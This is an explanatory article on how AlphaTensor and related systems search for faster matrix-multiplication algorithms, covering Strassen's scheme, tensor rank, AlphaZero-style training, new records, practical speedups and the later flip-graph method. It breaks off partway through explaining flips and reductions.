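# AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve: search and learning in algorithm discovery

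## What are these systems searching for, and what is search and learning?

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve are systems that look for better algorithms. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and a better one reaches the same correct result with less work. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence laboratory, presented them in 2022, 2023 and 2025. AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. AlphaDev looks for short routines that sort a few numbers, and AlphaEvolve works on any problem for which a program can score attempted solutions. The first two use the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaEvolve instead uses language models and evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidates, changes the better ones, scores the results and repeats.

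These systems are easiest to judge on matrix multiplication, because mathematicians have been setting and breaking records on it since 1969.

### How seven multiplications do the work of eight

An algorithm's efficiency depends on how many basic operations it performs and, most importantly, on how that number grows with the size of the input. The usual way to multiply two n×n matrices A and B is to take each row of A with each column of B, multiply the n pairs of numbers and add the results. The product has n² entries, so this takes n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions. For 2×2 matrices, the top left entry is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, and computing all four entries takes eight multiplications and four additions.

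Mathematicians count the multiplications and largely ignore the additions because large matrices can be multiplied in blocks. A 1,000×1,000 matrix is also a 2×2 matrix whose four entries are 500×500 blocks, and the formulas for 2×2 matrices hold for blocks as well as numbers. Adding two of these blocks takes 250,000 additions. Multiplying them in the usual way takes 125 million multiplications and almost as many additions, which is about a thousand times the work. Saving one block multiplication therefore reduces the total work even if it requires many extra block additions. With single numbers, there would be little reason to ignore the additions.

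The German mathematician Volker Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal*, found a way to save one. His method first forms seven products, each a combination of entries of A times a combination of entries of B, and then builds the four entries of the result C from them:

```
m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
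m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆
```

To check the entry c₁₂, expand m₃ + m₅ to get a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct entry. Expanding c₁₁ the same way produces twelve terms, ten of which cancel in pairs. The check never swaps the order of a product, so entries of A always stay on the left and entries of B on the right. A method that relied on swapping them would fail for blocks because, unlike with numbers, XY and YX are usually different.

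A fixed recipe of this kind, for matrices of a given size and with a stated number of multiplications, is called a *scheme*. Strassen's scheme uses seven multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions, while the usual method uses eight multiplications and four additions. For a single pair of 2×2 matrices of numbers, saving one multiplication does not justify 14 more additions or subtractions. The gain comes from recursion, which means using the scheme again for each of the seven multiplications. With matrices of size 1,024, or 2¹⁰, cutting each matrix into four blocks turns one multiplication of size 1,024 into seven of size 512. Each of those turns into seven of size 256, and after ten rounds only single numbers remain. This takes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications, compared with 8¹⁰, or about 1,074 million, for the usual method.

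The additions offset much of this saving. By the formula in Strassen's paper, the full recursion at n = 1,024 needs about 1,689 million additions and subtractions, bringing the total to 1.97 billion operations, compared with 2.15 billion for the usual method. Stopping after six rounds and using the usual method on the remaining 16×16 blocks reduces the total to about 1.11 billion, roughly half that of the usual method alone. The advantage grows with size because each doubling of n multiplies the number of operations by about seven, rather than eight.

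### The exponent

Applying Strassen's scheme recursively k times multiplies N×N matrices, where N = 2ᵏ, with 7ᵏ multiplications, which is N raised to the power log₂ 7, about 2.807. There are always fewer than six times as many additions as multiplications, so the additions don't change the exponent. Similarly, any scheme that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications can be applied recursively to blocks, giving an algorithm whose number of operations grows as N raised to the power log_n R.

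This rule shows how much a saving in a small case matters. Two rounds of Strassen's algorithm multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications, which gives a power of log₄ 49, again 2.807. A scheme with 48 would lower the power to about 2.792. For 3×3 matrices, 23 multiplications give 2.854, which is worse than Strassen's algorithm, and a scheme would need 21 or fewer to beat it.

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) defines the *exponent* of matrix multiplication, written ω, as the infimum of the powers that algorithms can reach, so algorithms can come arbitrarily close to ω even if none attains it. It cannot be less than 2, because an algorithm must at least write down the n² entries of the result. Researchers brought the best upper bound from Strassen's 2.807 to about 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October 2026, and other researchers have since reproduced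 that bound. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI released a further proof, partly formalised in the proof assistant Lean, that no algorithm can go below 9/4, which would make ω exactly 9/4.

The exponent describes very large matrices and can be a bad guide to the ones people actually multiply. Pass gives an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4, but calls it "galactic", meaning that the constant factors are so large that no real matrix would be big enough to benefit. Small schemes are a separate line of research with its own records, and AlphaTensor searched for schemes of this kind.

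### Schemes as sums of simple tensors

To search for schemes by computer, one needs to express what makes a scheme correct in a form that a machine can handle. The standard form is a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. The matrix multiplication tensor for 2×2 matrices has size 4×4×4, with one direction for the entries of A, one for the entries of B and one for the entries of C. A cell holds 1 if the usual formula for its entry of C includes the product of its entries of A and B, and 0 otherwise. For example, c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, so the cells (a₁₁, b₁₁, c₁₁) and (a₁₂, b₂₁, c₁₁) each hold 1. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

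A single multiplication in a scheme also corresponds to an array, of an especially simple kind. Three lists of coefficients describe it: u gives the combination of A's entries, v the combination of B's entries, and w the way the product enters the entries of C. The array u⊗v⊗w holds, in the cell (i, j, k), the number uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. Strassen's m₃ is a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), and it enters c₁₂ and c₂₂ with a plus sign. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, its lists are

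u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1), w = (0, 1, 0, 1).

The resulting array has four nonzero cells. Only one of them, (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂), belongs in the multiplication tensor, so other products have to cancel the remaining three. For instance, the cell (a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₂) holds −1, and m₅ contributes the +1 that cancels it.

A scheme with R multiplications is correct exactly when its R simple arrays add up, cell by cell, to the multiplication tensor T:

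T = u⁽¹⁾⊗v⁽¹⁾⊗w⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾⊗v⁽ᴿ⁾⊗w⁽ᴿ⁾

Every scheme gives such a sum, and anyone who finds such a sum can read a working multiplication method from the lists. Finding a faster scheme therefore means finding a way to write one fixed array as a sum of fewer simple ones.

The number of terms R is the *rank* of the scheme. The sizes of the two matrices make up the *format*, written 4×5×5 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix, and the rank of a format is the smallest R of any possible scheme for it. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) reports that this smallest value was known for only a few very small formats. For 2×2×2 it is seven, since a proof rules out six. For 3×3×3 the best known scheme used 23 multiplications, while the best general proof showed only that at least 19 are necessary. A record is the best scheme anyone has found, and for most formats nobody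 knows whether a better one exists.

### Number systems, and why good schemes are hard to find

Whether the unwanted cells cancel depends on which numbers are allowed. More of them can cancel in arithmetic *mod 2*, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose that a scheme gives c₁₁ as a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ + 2a₂₂b₁₂. The scheme is wrong in ordinary arithmetic but correct mod 2, where 2 equals 0 and the last term disappears. A scheme that is correct in ordinary arithmetic also works mod 2 if its coefficients are whole numbers. Strassen's scheme is an example, and mod 2 you can even replace all its minus signs with plus signs. A scheme that contains the fraction ½ does not carry over, because dividing by 2 would mean dividing by 0.

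Rational coefficients (whole numbers and fractions) suit the matrices of ordinary numbers used in engineering and neural networks. Complex coefficients, which involve the square root of −1, give the terms in a scheme more ways to cancel. Such a scheme is still correct for matrices of ordinary numbers, but its intermediate steps multiply complex numbers, and each of those multiplications requires at least three ordinary ones. The same format can therefore have different records mod 2, over the rationals and over the complex numbers, so a headline about "4×4 matrices" means little unless it specifies which record was broken.

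In any of these systems, checking a scheme is easy. For 4×4 matrices, the tensor T has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, and a computer can add up 49 simple arrays of that size and compare the total with T in a fraction of a second. Finding a scheme is much harder. Even mod 2, there are about 281 trillion choices for a single term, because each of the lists u, v and w has 16 entries that can be 0 or 1, and the scheme needs nearly fifty terms that add up to exactly T. With coefficients from −2 to 2, there are more than 10³³ choices for each term.

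Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) introduced AlphaTensor in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. They point out that efficient methods of computing the rank of ordinary two-dimensional matrices have existed for over two centuries, but that the problem is NP-hard for three-dimensional tensors, which means nobody has an efficient method that works in every case. Earlier researchers had tried to solve it by hand, by numerical optimisation and with programs for solving logical puzzles, usually adding their own rules of thumb to narrow the search. Fawzi and colleagues thought those rules were probably not the best possible, and proposed letting a program learn better ones.

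A problem like this suits a machine that makes a great many attempts, because a program can check every scheme without an expert and reject all the wrong ones. Board games have the same property, since the rules determine who has won.

### AlphaZero

The strongest chess programs before AlphaZero combined very fast search with human knowledge. Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, scored positions by features people chose, such as material, king safety and pawn structure, and searched tens of millions of positions a second. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of the game but none of that knowledge.

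Its central component is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters. For a position s, the network computes a list p of probabilities, one for each legal move, and a number v that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters are random at the start, so both outputs are useless at first.

The second part is Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the program explores many short lines of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, moves that led to good positions in earlier lines, and moves it has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the program averages the network's estimate v of that position into the value of every move that led there. Promising moves collect more visits, and the visit counts give new move probabilities, π. These are usually better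 than p, which the network produces without looking ahead.

The third part is training. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself, choosing its moves from π, and the rules supply the final result z. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the estimate v was far from the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p agree with the search's probabilities π. The last term, weighted by a constant c, keeps the parameters from growing too large. After training, the network's predictions before any search are closer to what previously required a search, so the next search starts from better predictions and gets further. Its results become the next training data, and the cycle repeats.

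In tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, though this training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The same algorithm, trained separately for each game, also beat the leading shogi program and an earlier DeepMind program at Go. At chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. The two ran on different hardware, so these figures do not compare how much computation the programs used, but they show how much search a good learned judgement of positions can replace.

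### Sutton's phrase, and a test outside games

The phrase "search and learning" comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on seventy years of artificial intelligence research. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods that can use more computing power eventually work better. He calls search and learning "the two most important classes of techniques for utilizing massive amounts of computation". In algorithm discovery, a computer searches by trying many candidates, and a model trained on data or feedback guides which ones to try.

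Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, which don't all use search and learning in the same proportion. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on deep search and hardly any learning, while the successes in speech recognition came from statistics and learning on large amounts of data. So the essay gives no particular reason to expect a new problem to need both, and a fair test has to include a baseline, a simpler method applied to the same task.

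Finding algorithms also differs from playing games in ways that could make the method less effective. Fawzi and colleagues report that each step of their search has more than a trillion possible moves in most interesting cases, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. A game player only has to be better than its opponent, but a search for a scheme has no opponent and can reach a mathematical limit. No scheme can multiply 2×2 matrices with six multiplications, however much computing power is used to look for one, and for most larger formats nobody knew how far below the records the minimum was.

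AlphaZero went from playing random moves to beating a champion chess program in less than a day. AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve test whether search and learning, given a great deal of computing power, also produce sudden gains outside games. A sudden gain here means a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.

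## How did AlphaTensor turn matrix multiplication into a game, and what did it find?

AlphaZero can learn any activity that has positions, moves and a final score, and Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for schemes into such a game, called TensorGame. A scheme is a list of simple arrays that add up to the multiplication tensor T. The player starts with T, subtracts one simple array per move and tries to reach an array of zeros in as few moves as possible. If the player succeeds, the subtracted arrays add up to T, so every completed game gives a correct scheme, and the number of moves is its rank.

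### The rules

The first position is S₀ = T. On move t the player chooses three lists of coefficients, u, v and w, and the position becomes

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − u⊗v⊗w

The player loses one point for each move. The game ends when the array holds only zeros, or after 125 moves, the number of multiplications the usual method needs for 5×5 matrices, the largest in the training. A player who runs out of moves loses further points, based on an estimate of how many more moves the remaining array would take. The program makes this estimate by cutting the array into two-dimensional slices and adding up their ranks, which are easy to compute. The sum is never smaller than the array's true rank, so stalling does not improve a player's score.

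The coefficients must be whole numbers from −2 to 2, or 0 and 1 for schemes mod 2. Whole numbers avoid rounding, so a zero on the board is exactly zero. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that a good scheme may need other coefficients, such as ½, in which case the player can never find it. Even with this restriction, a move for 2×2 matrices consists of 12 coefficients with five options each, giving about 244 million possible moves. For 4×4 matrices, the number exceeds 10³³.

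### A game with 2×2 matrices

The obvious way to play on the 2×2 board is to remove its eight 1s one at a time. That takes eight moves, scores −8 and reproduces the usual method.

Strassen's scheme does it in seven, but for most of the game it seems to be getting nowhere. Suppose the player opens with m₃, whose array has one cell that belongs in T and three that do not. Subtracting it clears the first but fills the other three, which were empty, so the board now has ten nonzero cells instead of eight. The rest of the game goes like this:

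| Move | Product subtracted | Nonzero cells left |
|---|---|---|
| start | – | 8 |
| 1 | m₃ | 10 |
| 2 | m₅ | 10 |
| 3 | m₂ | 12 |
| 4 | m₄ | 12 |
| 5 | m₆ | 10 |
| 6 | m₇ | 8 |
| 7 | m₁ | 0 |

After six moves the board has eight nonzero cells, as many as at the start. But these eight form a single simple array, (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) entering c₁₁ and c₂₂, so m₁ removes them all in one move. A player who judged positions by counting nonzero cells would have rejected the first move. The penalty formula also overestimates the number of moves left at this point, because the slices give an estimate of two when one is enough. The network has to learn to estimate more accurately how many moves a position still needs, just as AlphaZero's network learned to evaluate chess positions by more than the number of pieces.

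The order of the moves does not affect the result, so these seven products can make up 5,040 different games. When two sequences of moves lead to the same array, AlphaTensor's search treats them as one position.

### What AlphaTensor adds to AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network gives a probability for every legal move, but AlphaTensor's game has 10³³ moves, too many for this to be possible. AlphaTensor's network instead generates a move piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it, much as a language model generates text. It samples 32 moves at each new position, and the tree search considers only those.

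Fawzi and colleagues also changed how the search values a position. AlphaZero uses the average result it expects, which makes sense against an opponent. TensorGame has no opponent and no randomness, and one excellent game is worth more than any number of fairly good ones. AlphaTensor's network therefore predicts a distribution of possible final scores, and the search uses the average of the top quarter.

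The network is a transformer, the design behind modern language models, adapted to three-dimensional arrays. It converts the cube of numbers into three square grids, one for each pair of directions, and repeatedly passes information between pairs of grids. It ignores the order of the rows and columns, because rearranging the slices of a tensor does not change its rank.

An untrained network making random moves on such a large board will almost never reach zero, so it learns little from its games. Fawzi and colleagues got around this by working backwards. Adding up randomly chosen terms gives a tensor with a known solution, so they made five million of these examples and trained the network to reproduce the solutions. For the first 10,000 training steps, 90% of the training data came from the examples. After that, 70% came from AlphaTensor's own games, 25% from the examples and 5% from its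 best games so far. The random tensors look quite different from matrix multiplication tensors, but training on both worked much better than training on either alone.

AlphaTensor also changes the basis. The tensor T describes multiplication in terms of the entries a₁₁, a₁₂ and so on, but combinations such as a₁₁ + a₁₂ work too, as long as the original entries can be recovered from them. This changes the numbers on the board but not the rank, and a scheme for the new board becomes a scheme for the old one by substitution. AlphaTensor plays on about 100,000 such boards for each format and needs to succeed on only one. Changing the basis also loosens the limit on coefficients a little, because translating a scheme back can make its coefficients larger. Some of the 4×4 schemes AlphaTensor found contain −3 and −4. However, the program chooses its bases so that whole numbers stay whole, so it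 still can't find schemes that use ½.

AlphaTensor also uses several smaller symmetries. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves u⊗v⊗w unchanged, so the program trains the network on only one of these versions. Before running the network on a position, it shuffles the coordinates and flips some of their signs, then undoes these changes in the output. Because the order of moves doesn't matter, it makes an extra training example from each finished game by swapping the last move with a random earlier one.

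A single network learned all the formats up to 5×5×5, and each game began with a randomly chosen format. Training took about a week on 64 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, while 1,600 copies of the player produced games on the newer TPU v4.

To see which parts mattered, Fawzi and colleagues repeated their search for 4×4 schemes in ordinary arithmetic, leaving out one part at a time. The table gives the best rank that each version found:

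| Version | Best rank for 4×4×4 |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaTensor | 49 |
| Without extra training on its best games | 52 |
| With a simpler way of predicting the range of scores | 52 |
| Without shuffling coordinates and signs | 53 |
| Without changes of basis | 58 |
| Without its own games (artificial examples only) | 60 |
| Without artificial examples | 64 |

Without the artificial examples, the system did no better than the usual method, which needs 64 multiplications. The complete system reached 49, the number that comes from applying Strassen's 1969 scheme twice. AlphaTensor therefore needed all the tested parts to match that result, although it started without knowing any scheme. None of the versions replaced the network with a simpler search using the same computing power, so these tests cannot show that learning was necessary.

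Training on many formats at once also helped. In arithmetic mod 2, a network trained on every format found a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications, while one trained only on 4×4 matrices got no lower than 49. Fawzi and colleagues traced the difference to two smaller formats. A new network quickly found a 47-multiplication scheme when they gave it the solutions for both 3×3×4 and 3×4×4, but not when they gave it only one of the two sets.

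### New records

AlphaTensor matched or improved the best known rank in every format it trained on. These are the records it broke, along with three square formats in which it only drew level:

| Format | Number system | Usual method | Old record | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4×4 | mod 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 |
| 5×5×5 | mod 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 |
| 3×4×5 | ordinary numbers | 60 | 48 | 47 |
| 4×4×5 | ordinary numbers | 80 | 64 | 63 |
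| 4×5×5 | ordinary numbers | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| 3×3×3 | ordinary numbers | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4×4 | ordinary numbers | 64 | 49 | 49 |
| 5×5×5 | ordinary numbers | 125 | 98 | 98 |

The result that drew the most attention was an algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in over fifty years. It works only in arithmetic mod 2, and AlphaTensor did not beat 49 for matrices of ordinary numbers.

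Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert the mod 2 schemes to ordinary arithmetic by changing some of their 1s to −1s, which sometimes works. A program for solving logical problems proved that no choice of signs works for any of their schemes with 47 or 96 multiplications. Some other scheme with 47 might still work for ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor's failure to find one does not rule it out because, as *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) points out, AlphaTensor can find lower ranks but cannot prove that a rank is impossible. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) did get below 49 for ordinary numbers, with a 48-multiplication scheme that contains the coefficient ½.

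The 47 was also the only new record with consequences for very large matrices. Applied recursively, it gives an exponent of log₄ 47, about 2.777, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's scheme. Rectangular schemes can also be applied recursively. An n×m×p scheme with R multiplications, combined with its two rotated versions, gives a square scheme whose exponent is 3 log R / log(nmp). For 4×5×5 with 76 multiplications, that is about 2.821, and the other new records in the table give exponents between 2.82 and 2.84, all worse than Strassen's. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's records did not lower the exponent even among simple recursive methods, and theorists had already lowered the general bound to about 2.373 using quite different methods.

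The new schemes are still useful as building blocks for formats of moderate size. For example, Strassen's scheme splits the product of a 5×8 matrix and an 8×10 matrix into seven smaller products. Because 5 is odd, three of these have the format 2×4×5 and four have the format 3×4×5. With 33 multiplications for each 2×4×5 product and 48 for each 3×4×5 product, the total is 291, the previous record. AlphaTensor's scheme uses 47 for 3×4×5, which reduces the total to 287. By trying many such combinations, Fawzi and colleagues improved the records for more than 70 formats with sides of up to 12.

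### Thousands of schemes, and a rule for any size

Mathematicians had known only one kind of 4×4 scheme with 49 multiplications, which was Strassen's scheme applied twice. AlphaTensor found more than 50,000 schemes with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic. Many of them could have been equivalent, meaning that a change of basis turns one into another, just as every 2×2 scheme with seven multiplications is equivalent to Strassen's. Fawzi and colleagues therefore compared the schemes using quantities that a change of basis does not alter. They found that at least 14,235 of the schemes are not equivalent to one another or to Strassen's scheme applied twice. These schemes did not improve any record, but they show that there are far more solutions with 49 multiplications than anyone had known, and some ran faster than others on real chips.

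The same game works for other operations that multiply two sets of numbers, such as multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix by a list of numbers. A skew-symmetric matrix is a square matrix in which the entry in row i and column j is the negative of the entry in row j and column i, so its diagonal is zero. Multiplying an n×n matrix of this kind by a list of n numbers takes n(n − 1) multiplications in the usual way, and the best previously known methods also needed about n² for large n. AlphaTensor solved the cases from n = 3 to n = 6. The researchers saw a pattern in its solutions and proved that the pattern gives a method for every n, using (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications.

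For n = 3, this means five multiplications instead of six. If the rows of the matrix are (0, a, b), (−a, 0, c) and (−b, −c, 0), and it multiplies the numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, a scheme of this kind is:

```
p₁ = a (x₂ − x₁)
p₂ = b (x₃ − x₁)
p₃ = c (x₃ − x₂)
q₁ = (a + b) x₁
q₂ = (c − a) x₂

y₁ = p₁ + p₂ + q₁
y₂ = p₁ + p₃ + q₂
y₃ = −p₁ − q₁ − q₂
```

The entry a appears twice in the matrix, once with each sign, and the method uses the single product p₁ for both. The q terms then correct the resulting errors. For n = 100, the method takes 5,049 multiplications instead of 9,900. The matrix has n(n − 1)/2 independent entries, and no method can use many fewer multiplications than that, so almost no further improvement is possible for large n. This result comes closest of any in the paper to a finished piece of mathematics, and people had to derive the general rule from four solved cases.

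Fawzi and colleagues also tested AlphaTensor on circular convolution, a signal-processing operation for which mathematicians already knew the optimal method. Working in arithmetic mod 17, AlphaTensor rediscovered that method, the discrete Fourier transform, for lists of two, four and eight numbers.

### Speed on real chips

A scheme with fewer multiplications isn't necessarily faster on a computer, so Fawzi and colleagues ran a separate experiment that rewarded speed directly. Whenever AlphaTensor completed a correct 4×4 scheme, a server with the target chip ran it on 8,192×8,192 matrices, each cut into sixteen 2,048×2,048 blocks. The chip's standard software multiplied the blocks, and the measured time became part of the score. One version used an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor then common in machine learning, and the other used Google's TPU v2.

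Such small differences were hard to measure. In repeated timings of the same scheme on the V100, its measured advantage over Strassen's scheme applied twice ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the chip's clock speed kept changing. Fawzi and colleagues therefore timed the two schemes in alternation, and they fixed the V100's clock speed for the final figures.

*Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the median speedups over standard multiplication at this size as 8.5% on the V100 and 10.3% on the TPU. Strassen's scheme, applied twice, already gained about 4.2% on the V100 and 6.6% on the TPU. AlphaTensor's own contribution was therefore about four percentage points on each chip. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, speak of 10–20%, which is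 more than the V100 figure at the size used in the search. The speedups do tend to be greater for larger matrices, as these results for the TPU show:

| Matrix size | Strassen's scheme twice | AlphaTensor, tuned for 8,192 | AlphaTensor, tuned for 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 12,288 | 8.9% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

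The fast schemes use as many multiplications as Strassen's applied twice, and more additions. They run faster because the compiler for these chips can merge their steps more efficiently. A scheme tuned for one chip did less well on the other. The timings leave out cutting the matrices into blocks and reassembling the result, which Fawzi and colleagues argue would take almost no time in a carefully written program.

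### Why fast schemes are seldom used

Replacing 64 block multiplications with 49 would make a program 31% faster if nothing else took any time. On the V100 the actual speedup was 8.5%, so other overhead offset most of the potential gain.

Additions are only part of the explanation. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) counts every operation and finds that one round of Strassen's scheme needs fewer than the usual method from n = 16 upwards. Yet the programs it surveys, for ordinary processors and graphics chips, start to run faster than the usual method only at sizes between about 900 and 20,000, depending on the program. Much of this gap comes from moving data. A fast scheme has to form combinations of blocks, store them, multiply them, store the products and read them back to assemble the result. Modern chips multiply so quickly that the time spent waiting for memory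 can easily exceed the time saved on arithmetic. Many of the multiplications in machine learning are also too small, or the wrong shape, to benefit.

A new scheme also has to compete in practice with the usual method, which chip makers have spent years tuning. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimate in *FalconGEMM* that AlphaTensor's discoveries raised the number of usable schemes to around a hundred. Combined with the different chips, number formats and settings, these give millions of possible programs, too many to write by hand. Their system generates the programs automatically, merges steps to reduce memory access, and predicts whether a fast scheme will save time for each matrix shape. It beat the standard libraries by 7.6–17.9% on average across several processors and graphics chips, and earlier implementations of fast schemes, including AlphaTensor's, by 12.4–55.6%. It also sped up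 the stage in which a language model processes its prompt by 11–18% for the models they tested. These gains took considerable engineering beyond the schemes themselves.

Fast schemes can also be less accurate than the usual method, because computers round most numbers and these schemes add and subtract large quantities that are supposed to cancel later. In Strassen's formula c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, with a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 100,000,000, the correct answer is 1. But m₃ is 1 − 100,000,000, which a computer working in single precision, with about seven significant digits, rounds to −100,000,000. Adding m₅, which is 100,000,000, gives 0. The usual method gets 1 because it never subtracts b₂₂ from b₁₂.

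Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication*, describe the size of such errors with a *growth factor*, which is 12 for Strassen's scheme. Each time the matrices double in size, the bound on the worst error becomes about 12 times as large. For the usual method it becomes about 4 times as large, because each entry adds up twice as many products and each product goes through up to twice as many roundings. Typical errors are much smaller than these bounds. *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication* (2015) argues that the loss of accuracy is "not prohibitive" where people would actually use fast schemes, and proposes ways to reduce it. Dumas and colleagues also found variants of Strassen's scheme that lose less accuracy.

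AlphaTensor's search did not account for rounding, and its 4×4 schemes vary widely in how much rounding affects them. On one standard measure, where lower is better, Strassen's scheme applied twice scores 144, and the new schemes range from 136 to 1,046.

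## How soon did other researchers beat AlphaTensor, and by what method?

AlphaTensor's record for multiplying 5×5 matrices mod 2 lasted three days. Fawzi and colleagues published their scheme with 96 multiplications on 5 October 2022, and Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) presented one with 95 on 8 October in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵*. The letters in the title are the surname initials of Fawzi and colleagues.

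The same note gives a new 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications mod 2, the same number as AlphaTensor's. Kauers and Moosbauer derived it from the usual method, which takes 64 multiplications, and used only the knowledge from AlphaTensor that 47 was possible. They made their 5×5 scheme by altering AlphaTensor's. The technology news site Slashdot said the reply came so quickly because it built on DeepMind's work, but this is true only of the 5×5 scheme.

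### Computer searches before AlphaTensor

Researchers had been searching for schemes by computer for years before AlphaTensor. In 2013 Alexey Smirnov used numerical optimisation, adjusting real-valued coefficients until the simple arrays added up almost exactly to the multiplication tensor T, then rounding the coefficients to exact values. This produced the records for 3×3×4, 3×3×5 and 3×4×4 that AlphaTensor later matched. In 2021 Smirnov and Alexandre Sedoglavic set the 5×5 record of 98, which AlphaTensor improved on mod 2 a year later. Perminov (2026) notes in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* that the numerical method often produces fractions or large whole numbers that are awkward to use.

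Marijn Heule, Kauers and Martina Seidl used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy many true-or-false conditions at once. Modulo 2, every coefficient is 0 or 1, so the requirements for a correct scheme can be written as such conditions. Even for 3×3 matrices and 23 multiplications, the problem is too hard to solve directly, and a solver can run for days without an answer. The three combined solvers with local search from random starting points and found more than 17,000 schemes, no two of them equivalent.

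These programs start from something incorrect and try to repair it, and AlphaTensor has no scheme until the last move of its game. Kauers and Moosbauer instead start from a correct scheme and make only changes that keep it correct.

### Flips and reductions

Two months after the note, Kauers and Moosbauer explained their method. Write a, b and c for the three lists of coefficients in a term, and suppose that two terms have the same first list. Then

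```
a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗(b + b′)⊗c + a⊗b′⊗(c′ − c)
```

We can check this by expanding the right-hand side, which gives a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ − a⊗b′⊗c. The second and fourth terms cancel, leaving the left-hand side. Replacing the two terms on the left with the two on the right is called a *flip*. It works the same way when two terms share their second or third list.

The usual method for 2×2 matrices is a simple example. It adds the product a₁₁b₁₁ to c₁₁ and the product a₁₁b₁₂ to c₁₂. Both products use a₁₁, so a flip is possible. The flip replaces the first product with a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂), which adds an unwanted a₁₁b₁₂ to c₁₁. To cancel it, the new scheme subtracts a₁₁b₁₂ from c₁₁ as well as adding it to c₁₂. The scheme is still correct and still has eight multiplications.

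A flip saves nothing by itself, but it changes which terms have lists in common, and sometimes two terms end up sharing two lists:

```
a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b⊗c′ = a⊗b⊗(c + c′)
```

The scheme on the left computes the same product twice, so one multiplication can go. This is a *reduction*. A slightly more general reduction applies when one product is the sum of two others:

```
a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ + a⊗(b + b′)⊗c″ = a⊗b⊗(c + c″) + a⊗b′⊗(c′ + c″)
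```

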